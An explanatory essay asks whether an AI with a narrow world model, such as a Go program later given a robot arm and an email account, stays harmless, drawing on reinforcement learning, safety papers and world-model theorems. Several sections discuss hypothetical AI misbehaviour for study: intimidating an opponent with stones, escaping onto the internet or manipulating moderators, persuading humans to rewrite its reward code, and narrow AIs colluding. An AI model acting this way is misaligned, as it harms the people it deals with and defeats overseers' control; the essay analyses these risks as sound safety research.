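# Whether a narrow world model limits what an AI can do with newly granted actuators

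## Actuators, policies and world models

An AI system that has learned a single job can later gain new ways of acting on the world. For example, a program might play the board game Go better than any human and have never done anything else. Its owner then connects it to a robot arm so that it can place its own stones, and to an email account so that it can arrange its own matches. The arm could also knock over a lamp, and the account can write to anyone. Some people would say the program must still be harmless because it knows nothing beyond Go. Testing that claim requires exact terms for the program's parts.

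Programs like this exist, but without the arm and the inbox. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Plaat's textbook on game-playing machines, *Learning to Play* (2026), takes that match as its starting point. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with a network that held no information about Go and improved by playing against itself. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0 (DeepMind, 2017). The next version, AlphaZero, is the best model for the program with the arm, because its makers described its workings in detail. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used one learning method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but they trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that plays Go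 has never processed a chess position or an email.

### States, actions and actuators

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. An agent is a system that observes and acts. In Plaat's account of board games, the state (s) is the position on the board, an action (a) is a move, and the reward is the result at the end of the game.

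The action space is the set of actions a system can choose among at each step. Go has a small action space of 362 actions. A player can place a stone on any of the 361 points of the 19-by-19 board, or pass. The rules forbid some of these actions in a given position, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

An actuator is any means by which a system affects the world, from a motor to a software tool. The robot arm is an actuator in the everyday sense, and the email account is one too, since sending a message changes the world. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) likewise counts both a robot's motors and a software agent's tools as part of the agent's "embodiment".

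Actuators and action spaces can change separately. An engineer could wire up the arm so that each of the program's 362 outputs triggers one fixed motion. The output for the centre point, for example, would make the arm fetch a stone and place it there. The program would then have a new actuator but the same action space. If the engineer instead gave the program control of the joints, the action space would grow too. An arm with six joints, each of which can turn a little forward, turn a little back or stay put, offers 3⁶ = 729 actions at every step, about twice as many as Go. Email offers far more actions, since 26 letters and a space can form roughly 200 trillion different ten-character messages.

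Much of the theory assumes a fixed action space. Zhu does so explicitly, for simplicity, and sketches how to remove the assumption by adding a variable b for the embodiment. The available observations, the available actions, the effects of those actions and the agent's way of choosing would all depend on b. Connecting the arm changes b. Strictly speaking, a new actuator therefore replaces the original mathematical problem with a new one, while the Go program's solution is to the original problem.

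That solution is a policy, the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability that the system takes action a in state s. AlphaZero's neural network computes a policy in a single pass. It takes in the board position and outputs a probability for every move, along with a number v that estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). In Go, the current position is nearly enough to choose a move, though the rules against repeating a position require some memory. A policy for controlling the arm would need some history, because a single camera image does not show whether the arm is moving. Zhu therefore defines a policy over the whole record of past observations and actions, together with the current task.

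### Predicting what an action does

A world model is a system's stored or implicit predictions of what follows from each action in each situation. Its standard form is P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s', given that the system takes action a in state s. In Go this is almost trivial, because a legal move leads to exactly one new position, with probability 1. An arm is less dependable. Suppose that the gripper holds a stone above a chosen point and the action is to open the gripper. With invented numbers, the world model might contain these two lines:

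P(stone on the chosen point | stone held above it, open gripper) = 0.95  
P(stone on the neighbouring point | stone held above it, open gripper) = 0.05

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this model gives zero probability to a stone bouncing off the table. If a real stone does that once in a hundred drops, the model is wrong by 0.01 on that outcome. It can still count as a world model under the definition in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which includes any approximation of the true probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound ε. Zhu uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The stricter definition is more useful here because it ties the model to particular actions and their results.

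The Go program's world model is narrow in a precise sense, because its states are all board positions and its actions are all moves. It has no representation of email, not even an incorrect one, so it can't represent sending a message or the recipient having read it.

### Choosing by planning

A planner picks actions by predicting their results with a world model and comparing them, so two planners with the same goal and options can act differently if their world models differ. Suppose the program with the invented arm is choosing between two points on the board. A stone on point A gives a 60% chance of winning, but the chance falls to 20% if the stone slips to the neighbouring point. Point B gives 59% whether or not the stone slips. A planner that has only the rules of Go assumes that every stone lands where it should, and picks A. A planner that also has the two lines about the gripper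 computes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.58 for A and 0.59 for B, and picks B.

AlphaZero does this many moves deep. Before each move it simulates a series of continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training. At every step of a continuation, the search favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable and that have led to good positions. AlphaZero then plays one of the moves that the search visited most. Its world model is just the rulebook. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the search uses the rules to determine three things: the position that follows each move, the moves available there, and whether the game is over.

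A planner can also learn its world model. The same researchers built MuZero, a program that was not given the rules of the games it played. It received a list of legal moves only for the actual position on the board. Inside its search, it relied on its own predictions, and nothing blocked illegal moves. The network soon stopped proposing them because they never occurred in the games it trained on. MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go. Its learned model also still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches it had trained with.

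MuZero's model is also narrow because it is designed to predict only the reward, the value of the position and the move to play. Training does not require its internal state to match the real board or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. A world model can therefore support superhuman play while omitting details of its own domain that don't affect the score.

### Learning from reward alone

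Model-free learning does without P(s'|s,a). A system of this kind acts, receives rewards and adjusts its estimate of how good each action is. In Q-learning, a well-known method of this type, the estimate for action a in state s is a number Q(s,a), and after each step the system applies the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

where r is the reward just received, s' is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a' available there, γ sets how much future rewards count and α sets the size of each correction. Suppose that the score for opening the gripper stands at 0.50, that no reward arrives yet, and that the best action in the next state has a score of 0.70. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the new score is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. After thousands of drops the score may be very accurate, and yet the table holds no record of where the stone goes.

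If the owner now wants the stones back in their bowl, a planner can keep its predictions about the gripper and judge the outcomes against the new goal, but the Q-learner has to learn new scores.

Which approach works better depends on the task. Before MuZero, model-free methods held the records on Atari video games, while planning dominated chess and Go. MuZero then beat R2D2, the strongest model-free system, on 42 of 57 Atari games. In a more direct comparison on *Ms. Pacman*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The model-free version learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. But extra search during play helped far less on Atari than on Go, and the trained MuZero did well on Atari even when it took its moves straight from the policy network.

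"Model-free" describes how a system learned and is a weaker guide to what the system contains. A network trained on reward alone may still learn to predict the effects of its actions, because such predictions help it get more reward. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence of implicit world models in model-free agents, and in some cases of something like planning.

### Training and deployment

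An optimizer is a process that selects actions or policies by how well they score on an objective. AlphaZero contains two. The tree search selects actions. The other is gradient descent, a procedure that nudges the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, in whatever direction reduces an error score. For AlphaZero that score is

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of a game and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term penalises inaccurate predictions. The second term penalises a gap between the network's move probabilities, **p**, and the proportion of search visits each move received, **π**. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. Search and gradient descent are two optimizers that improve each other's inputs. The search finds better moves than the network proposes by itself, gradient descent trains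 the network to propose those moves, and the improved network guides the next search.

Gradient descent happens during training. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps from random weights, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to update the network. Deployment is the phase in which people use the finished system. For its matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four chips and took a minute per move. Developers commonly stop changing the weights at deployment, although a system with frozen weights may still adapt its behaviour to what it observes. AlphaZero still runs its search in deployment, so it continues to select actions by their predicted results after it has stopped learning.

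The AI receives the arm and the email account after training. Its self-play games involved neither, and gradient descent never adjusted its weights in response to anything an arm or an email did.

### Software agents with accounts

Companies routinely connect AI models to accounts and tools after training, though they don't seem to do this with Go programs. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside its chatbot ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the conversation. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then the entry price for individuals had generally been $100. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) says a Dot can browse the web, send emails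 and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user has connected. Meta's assistant Muse and a product from the startup Instinct compete with Dots.

OpenAI trains the model, and each user chooses its actuators. Users who connect different apps give the same model different action spaces. There are more than eight quadrillion ways to pick five apps out of 4,000, so no developer can cover every combination in training. The model using a given set of actuators can also change. In November, OpenAI began routing a Dot's tasks to different models depending on the work, so several policies may use the same inbox.

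Users decide which actions a Dot may take on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In one use advertised in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a recently bought television has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. That brings them close to the Go program's situation, but the Go program trained only on games of Go, whereas large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, train on internet-scale text, which Zhu notes is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences.

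## Limits on action and limits on knowledge

Before anyone connects the arm, the Go program is harmless for two reasons: its outputs only place stones, and its world model contains only stones. Adding the arm and the email account removes the first limit but not the second. How safe the program remains depends on how much its narrow world model prevents it from doing harm with the arm and the account.

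Action confinement is safety that comes from limiting which actions a system can take. If H is a set of harmful outcomes and δ is a small tolerated probability, confinement holds when

P(H | π) ≤ δ for every policy π that the system's actuators can carry out.

The probability is the true one, not the system's estimate, and "every policy" includes those the system would never choose. A rough check is to imagine an expert saboteur using the same actuators. If the saboteur couldn't do any damage either, the safety comes from limits on the actuators.

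Knowledge narrowness is safety that comes from a system not representing the harm its actions could do. Some available policy does lead to a harmful outcome H, but the world model doesn't represent H, so the system can't choose that policy because it leads to H, or reject it for that reason.

The number of available actions is a poor guide to how confined a system is. A system whose only actuator is a button has very few actions, but it is not confined if the button opens a dam. The six-jointed arm, with its 729 actions per step, can perform about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences in ten steps. If one of them reliably knocks over the lamp, confinement does not protect the lamp. The Go program knows nothing about lamps, which removes only one reason for choosing that sequence, and the program can still perform it.

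*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists narrowing an AI's knowledge and reducing the scope of its actions as separate measures a developer can take. The paper calls the available actions "affordances" and illustrates the difference with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis in which a person may be very intelligent but have no way to affect the world.

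Knowledge can also be narrow in some respects and broad in others. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish models of the outside world, of the system's own body, of other agents and of its own mind. A robot might model a room accurately and still hurt someone because it can't predict the swing of its heavy arm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect a model of people's beliefs and intentions to help a system act safely around them, but also to make it better at deceiving them.

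### Four combinations

Real systems exist with every combination of wide or narrow actions and wide or narrow knowledge. Actions are "wide" if a saboteur could use them to do serious harm.

| | Narrow knowledge | Wide knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow actions** | AlphaZero playing Go against itself | Llama Guard, Meta's language model for labelling messages safe or unsafe |
| **Wide actions** | An algorithm that fills social media feeds | OpenAI's Dots |

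Llama Guard started as a general language model, so it may well contain a lot of information about poisons and fraud, but it can only use that information to issue a label. Bengio and colleagues propose taking this combination of broad knowledge and limited action much further with Scientist AI, a system that would have a broad world model but would only output the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Each question has one correct probability according to that world model, so the system could not select an output for its effects.

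They also describe how a user could undo this by writing a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Like the owner of the Go program, this user adds actuators to a confined system, but the Scientist AI already has the knowledge needed to use them.

Feed algorithms, by contrast, have narrow knowledge but wide reach. Russell (2019) points out in *Human Compatible* that they aren't particularly intelligent and yet directly influence billions of people. A Dot has both wide knowledge and wide actions, so its safety has to come from something other than limits on either, such as the model's training or the user's controls.

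### Stones that spell a threat

AlphaGo could threaten its opponent using only ordinary moves. In a thought experiment familiar from AI safety discussions, it arranges its stones to spell a death threat, and the frightened opponent resigns. The board has room for three rows of five letters, each three points wide and five high, so LOSE OR DIE would fit and take about ninety stones, though the opponent's stones would get in the way.

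AlphaGo never tries this. More computing power wouldn't change that, because a longer search only examines more continuations of the same game. A larger board wouldn't help either. AlphaGo's model of Go contains no human psychology, so nothing in it connects a pattern of stones with an opponent who values staying alive more than winning. Russell notes that AlphaGo doesn't even try to exploit ordinary human error. In a lost position it moves more or less at random instead of setting a trap, because it assumes its opponent will play perfectly.

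AlphaGo lacks a model of its opponent, which keeps it from an easier way to win. A player who could simulate the opponent's brain exactly could check a plan by running the simulation, while a player who can't has to prepare for every possible reply. Finding a winning plan is in NP in the first case and PSPACE-hard in the second, so the first is probably much easier.

In a more ambitious sequel to the thought experiment, a superintelligent program picks stocks and can gather information by sending web requests to Wikipedia. Many people expect such a program to find a security flaw and escape onto the internet, or to plant manipulative messages for Wikipedia's moderators. The argument by analogy with AlphaGo is that it would do neither, even though suitable requests exist, because it looks for good actions within its model of web requests, and that model contains no such flaws. This is much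 less convincing than the original example, because the program could acquire the missing knowledge by reading Wikipedia's articles about security flaws and about its own moderators.

AlphaGo's lack of language seems a better explanation for why it refrains than the claim that it is not really an agent. A person trying to threaten an unknown alien species by arranging pebbles would be in a similar position. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) classifies AlphaGo, along with AlphaZero and MuZero, as an "agentic planner" because it uses a model of the game to select moves in pursuit of a win.

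A program that improves by small steps also has no path to the full message, because part of a threat frightens nobody and is probably bad Go play. Someone could test this by adding a cheat code to the game, such as an instant win for spelling one short word, and seeing which training methods discover it.

The most important reply for new actuators is that different training could teach a system to intimidate people without any change to its action space. AlphaGo learned from games by strong players and from games against itself, and neither did much to train it to model human fear. If it had trained against an accurate simulation of a human, it would probably have learned to intimidate reasonably well with the same moves, especially if the simulated human never adapted. Its harmlessness in this respect depends on its practice opponents, which a developer could change.

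### The argument that ignorance protects

The reasoning behind the AlphaGo example applies to any narrow system, and it has four premises:

1. To use an action deliberately for an effect, a system must represent that the action leads to that effect.
2. A narrow system's model does not represent the harmful effects of its actions.
3. The model does not grow.
4. Harm that is not deliberate is rare or small.

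If all four premises hold, a narrow system will do little harm with any actuators it receives. Premises 1 to 3 rule out deliberate harm, both at first and later, and premise 4 deals with accidents. AlphaZero with frozen weights satisfies the first three about as well as any capable system could.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for a planner but doubtful for a policy trained directly on its results. A feed algorithm can work with only a score for each post. If alarming posts keep people clicking, training raises their scores, and the algorithm comes to exploit alarm without representing it. Russell describes a subtler version, in which the algorithm gets more clicks by changing users' preferences until the users are easier to predict. He also blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, which doesn't follow from the mechanism alone.

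A defender of premise 1 can answer that none of these effects is deliberate. But then the effects fall under premise 4, and an effect that training has reinforced millions of times is unlikely to be rare. The defender might do better to argue that capable policies do contain world models, as a theorem by Richens and colleagues implies for sufficiently general agents.

Premise 2 is false of systems that have a narrow job but broad knowledge. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between "narrow AI" and artificial general intelligence confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. Calling a system "narrow" can also confuse what it does with what it knows. A language model that only sorts invoices may retain much of what it learned from the internet. Other systems have narrow knowledge that includes the harm. For example, a self-driving car has to predict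 collisions with pedestrians to avoid them.

Continual learning makes premise 3 false, whether the system updates its weights or stores lasting memories, and so does exploration if the system learns from the results. Premise 3 may be false even if the weights are frozen, because a system capable of in-context learning can read a description of its new email account and use the account within the same session. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list persistence as a separate safety-relevant property, since a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to benefit from exploring and to drift from its design.

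Whether premise 4 holds depends mostly on the actuator. If it moves at random, a toy arm might break a lamp, while an industrial arm could kill someone. The controller doesn't need to know what a person is to do either. Ignorance may even raise the risk, since a system can't avoid an outcome that it doesn't represent. The researcher Eric Drexler has used this reasoning to argue that broad knowledge can make a system safer.

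Carlsmith's work suggests a more modest version of premise 4. He compares accidental damage to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. A system that isn't seeking power can do a lot of harm, but that harm is more easily limited by the power the system already has, and unlike an adversary, it won't resist when people try to stop it. The worst possible accident therefore depends on the actuators, so whoever connects a stronger arm makes a worse accident possible.

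### Proposals that rely on ignorance

Carlsmith is concerned that humans could permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power. He considers only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as hacking or persuasion, that make plans, and that have "strategic awareness". This means that their models are broad and accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and a system also qualifies if it behaves closely enough as though it had such a model.

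By these definitions, AlphaZero plans but has no strategic awareness, and giving it an email account wouldn't change that. The planning condition doesn't require particular opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may meet it. Carlsmith's conditions therefore support the idea that ignorance protects against power-seeking, but not against other harms, since a system with no plan for gaining power can still send a disastrous email.

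Bengio and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They divide agency into intelligence (which includes knowledge), affordances and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them. If so, removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A developer can restrict intelligence by training a system on limited data for a specific task, or by training a smaller system to copy a generalist model's behaviour on that task (distillation). Their examples of narrow AI are medical and scientific systems and self-driving cars.

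They conclude that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if the agents' limitations make the risk of losing control small enough, although several narrow AIs could collude. They recommend also limiting what such systems can do, so that a driving system can only drive and a drug-discovery system can only operate its laboratory equipment, possibly with a Scientist AI checking each proposed action for harm. For the Scientist AI itself, they restrict two of the three components of agency, because agency comes in degrees and they want redundancy. Giving a Go program an email account removes the limit on action that they recommend and leaves only the limit on knowledge.

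Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI, have hoped for a more powerful kind of narrow system. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky refers to a "Bounded Thing", built to carry out one task or class of tasks without destroying the world. Ideally it would reason extremely well about, say, materials, and badly about how to take over the world. Nobody knows how to build a system that reasons that well about materials without it also being able to reason well about taking over the world. More modest systems look encouraging. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists, and a model for drug research need not be trained on anything about politics or persuasion.

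Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is a more specific design. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines this type as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. The genie could be brilliant at physics and engineering, and its actions could be very powerful, because only its models of minds are restricted. This restriction should make it harder for the genie to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and should keep it from simulating a person in so much detail that the simulation is itself conscious. It might also make self-improvement less accessible.

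The designers would have to make premises 2 and 3 true of this system, because neither would hold by default. They would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that humans partly affect, which covers a great deal for a system working in the human world. Alternatively, they could use only algorithms they fully understand and have a person approve each new subject the AI starts to model. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to start a new model of humans every second. At that rate, someone would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

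The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the idea of keeping an AI from thinking about people deserves much attention yet. In a comment on Arbital, he says it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubts that it makes the problem much easier. He thinks that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a strong objection to relying on ignorance to restrain an AI that would otherwise manipulate people. It applies less to AlphaZero, which has no hidden tendency to manipulate anyone.

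### The view that any channel will do

The opposing view distinguishes chess as an abstract game from chess played in the real world. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* describes "logical" chess as a universe containing only the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions other ways to win at real-world chess, such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging or shooting them, switching pieces while they look away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Its most extravagant suggestion is to make badly designed circuits act as a radio and get onto a nearby wireless network.

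*Rich domain* defines a domain as "rich" when it has too many strategies for humans to find all the best ones and humans can't easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. It ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go, even though tic-tac-toe has simple rules. In these terms, AlphaGo planned in logical Go while playing a real-world match. People who hold this view expect a sufficiently intelligent system to notice the difference between the logical game and the real-world match.

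Russell writes that ordinary AlphaGo can't tamper with its reward because its model contains only the board and because it is not very intelligent. He then imagines a far more capable AlphaGo++, which would not accept that the board is the whole world, since that leaves too much unexplained, including where the opponent's moves come from. It would work out by experiment how its computer operates and infer that other beings must exist. It would then try patterns of stones to see whether those beings could interpret them, develop a language of patterns, and eventually persuade them to change its code so that it always receives the reward for winning.

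*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more formal argument for the last step. It analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward whenever the world is in a satisfactory state, it may conclude that its goal is the reward itself, not the state of the world. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has an incentive to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

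Both arguments assume an agent that can form hypotheses about the world behind its observations. AlphaGo++ also has to run experiments and revise its model based on the results. AlphaZero, with its fixed rulebook and frozen weights, can't do this. So the contrary view doesn't refute the four-premise argument as it applies to AlphaZero, but it makes premise 3 hard to believe for a highly capable learner with goals in the real world.

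Some people on this side of the debate argue that any capability is either permanently ruled out by such a learner's design, useless to it, or something it will very likely acquire. Someone whose goal requires a forklift, for example, learns to drive one, even if slowly and clumsily. Sceptics reply that each new kind of output requires a lot of separate learning. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills have often been harder for computers than abstract reasoning. On that view, a system that starts with only a robot arm could still need to learn a lot before it could fly drones or trade stocks, however well it reasons.

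## What an agent must know to use an actuator well

We can't say how fast a system would learn to drive a forklift until we know what it has to learn. Premise 1 of the argument that ignorance protects is that to use an actuator deliberately, an agent must represent its effect. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this claim since 1969, using the example of a person in front of a combination safe.

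### Having the right action and knowing which it is

Moore (1980), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*, points out that it is misleading to say someone can open a safe if they don't know the combination, even though they are physically able to make the turns that would open it. AI planning programs of the time typically ignored this difference between physical ability and knowledge, and counted a robot as able to achieve a result if it was able to perform an action that led to it.

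Moore thinks that someone who doesn't know the combination can't dial it because they can't tell which movements "dial the combination" refers to. He gives the same explanation for making a phone call without knowing the number and pushing a block without knowing its destination. He therefore considers it too specific to add "knows the combination" to the conditions for dialling it, since the other two actions would then need their own conditions. By Moore's definition, an agent can achieve a result with a simple action if it knows what the action is and knows that performing it will have that result.

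To carry out a longer plan, an agent only has to know the first step and know that it will know each later step when it gets there. For example, someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can still open it by reading the combination off a piece of paper and then dialing it. Not knowing the combination stops them only if they can't get to the paper.

*Constructive Knowledge*, by Jamroga and Ågotnes, gives a harder case. A banker sets a five-digit code, and a robber in the vault has to type it. A wrong code shuts the vault door and jails the robber. The rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on" always works, but the robber can't follow it because the vault looks the same whatever the code is. A usable rule has to prescribe the same action in situations that look the same. Logicians call such a rule a uniform strategy.

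Uniformity isn't enough either. Suppose that the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The robber even knows that one of the 100,000 strategies of this kind works, but not which one. The difference comes down to the order of two phrases. Let q′ stand for any situation that the robber can't tell apart from the real one, including the real one itself:

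An agent knows that a successful strategy exists when, for every q′, some strategy succeeds from q′. For the agent to know which strategy it is, the same strategy must succeed from every q′.

An early logic of knowledge and strategies did not capture this. In that logic, the robber is able to open the safe and knows it. Jamroga and Ågotnes introduce an operator for "constructive knowledge", which requires a single strategy that works in all the situations the agent considers possible. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) makes a similar distinction between "objective" ability, where a strategy has to succeed only from the actual situation, and "subjective" ability, where it has to succeed from every situation that seems possible. In a wartime example from *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), after receiving an intelligence report, the British know that they have a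 way to save a convoy but don't know what it is.

A system under action confinement lacks even the objective ability to do harm. The Go program with an email account has that ability, but its world model doesn't show which policies would do harm, or even that any would.

How much this protects anyone depends on the penalty for a mistake. If wrong codes had no penalty, "type every code in turn" would succeed from every q′, and the robber would know this. At five seconds per code, it would take less than six days. Someone else could also supply the strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out a production plan, which its own staff then carry out. The staff don't need to be able to find the plan themselves, and an AI doesn't either if its user tells it what to type.

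Moore also leaves some abilities out of his account of knowledge. A person might know piano notation and fingering and still be unable to play because they have never practised. Moore treats such skills as physical conditions for acting, like having hands. This complicates premise 1, because a trained neural network may be more like a practised pianist than like someone who has read a combination.

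### What competent behaviour reveals

Researchers have long disputed whether skilled behaviour requires a model at all. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour could emerge without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. The well-known "good regulator theorem" of 1970, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, seems to contradict him. But Richens and colleagues, who proved a much more informative theorem, point out that this one counts a policy as a "model" even if the policy does the same thing in every state.

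It concerns an agent that receives a goal and the history of states and actions so far, and picks its next action without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

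The agent's failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible policy. If that policy would reach a goal 50% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must reach it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

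Suppose that such an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Then its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P(s'|s,a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.11 at n = 51 and about 0.06 at n = 201. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to be competent at longer goals. Even a poor agent needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough, since with δ = 0.9 the bound is 0.1 at n = 501.

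The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a gripper lands a stone on the chosen point 70% of the time, and someone wants to recover this number from the agent's choices alone. They give the agent a goal it can reach in two ways. It can start with action a and then hit the point at most r times in ten drops, or start with b and then hit it more than r times. Every drop uses the same action from the same position, so the agent can't influence the number of hits, and its first action shows which outcome it is betting on.

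When r is 6, the bet "more than 6" wins with probability 0.65. When r is 7, "at most 7" wins with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches bets at r = 7, and the formula in the proof turns this into an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. An agent with δ = 0.2 must switch at the same point, because it has to succeed at least 80% as often as it would with the right bet, and the wrong bet would succeed only 54% as often at r = 6 and 62% as often at r = 7. The goal has depth 21, because each of the ten drops adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one. More drops allow a finer estimate.

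The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. Suppose a stone bounces off the table once in a hundred drops, so P = 0.01. With δ = 0.2 and n = 51, the permitted error is about 0.022, more than twice the probability, so the agent may behave as if stones never bounced. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would require competence at goals with about 25,000 sub-goals. An agent can therefore be very versatile with an arm and still not know about the rarer accidents the arm can cause.

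Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment tests how well the method extracts a model, not whether model-free training produces one.

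The theorem also uses "contains a world model" in a limited sense. It proves that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, but not that the agent plans with them or knows them in any deeper sense. This may be enough for premise 1, since an agent whose policy encodes what the arm does has some knowledge of the arm.

### A new actuator without a model

The result covers each action separately, so it applies to a new arm even if the agent has an excellent model of everything else. If no accurate estimate of the arm's effects can be extracted from the agent's policy, the agent's failure rate must exceed δ on at least one goal of depth n or less. So an agent with no accurate model of an actuator can't use it competently across a wide range of multi-step goals.

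Ignoring the arm doesn't help. As a step in their proof, Richens and colleagues show that adding an action never reduces the best achievable chance of reaching a goal. It often increases that chance, which raises the standard the agent must meet. Suppose a system's old actuators let it clear the board with probability 0.3 at best, and good use of the arm would raise this to 0.9. If the system carries on as before, its failure rate on this goal rises from 0 to 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67, and it fails every time on goals that require moving the arm.

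This guarantees only that the agent fails somewhere, and it might fail only on strange bets about ten drops of a stone. The agent also makes these bets on its first move, before it has tried the arm. An agent that can practise first may begin in complete ignorance and become competent later. Richens and colleagues expect some learning on the job to be unavoidable in domains too complex to model in advance.

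A second theorem in the same paper shows that myopic agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their next action, need no such model. To act perfectly, a myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely. If one button opens a door 2% of the time and another 1% of the time, the agent presses the first, as it would if the figures were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove the general result with an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they cannot be inferred from what the agent chooses.

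The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is a bigger problem for questions of safety. An agent can't make a shattered lamp whole again or unsend an email that the recipient has read. The betting argument requires the agent to return to the same state and repeat the action, which it can't do if the first attempt prevents it from returning. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what an agent must know to avoid irreversible harm, where knowledge would be most valuable.

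### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

Real policies are often partly random, and a robot's camera rarely shows the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

An agent that decides every bet by tossing a coin reveals nothing about the gripper, yet it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below ½, and the accuracy he can guarantee is lower. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, his error bound is about 0.21 at depth 51, roughly double the original figure, and 0.09 at depth 201, roughly one and a half times the original. An agent still can't use randomness to be highly competent while staying ignorant of the gripper.

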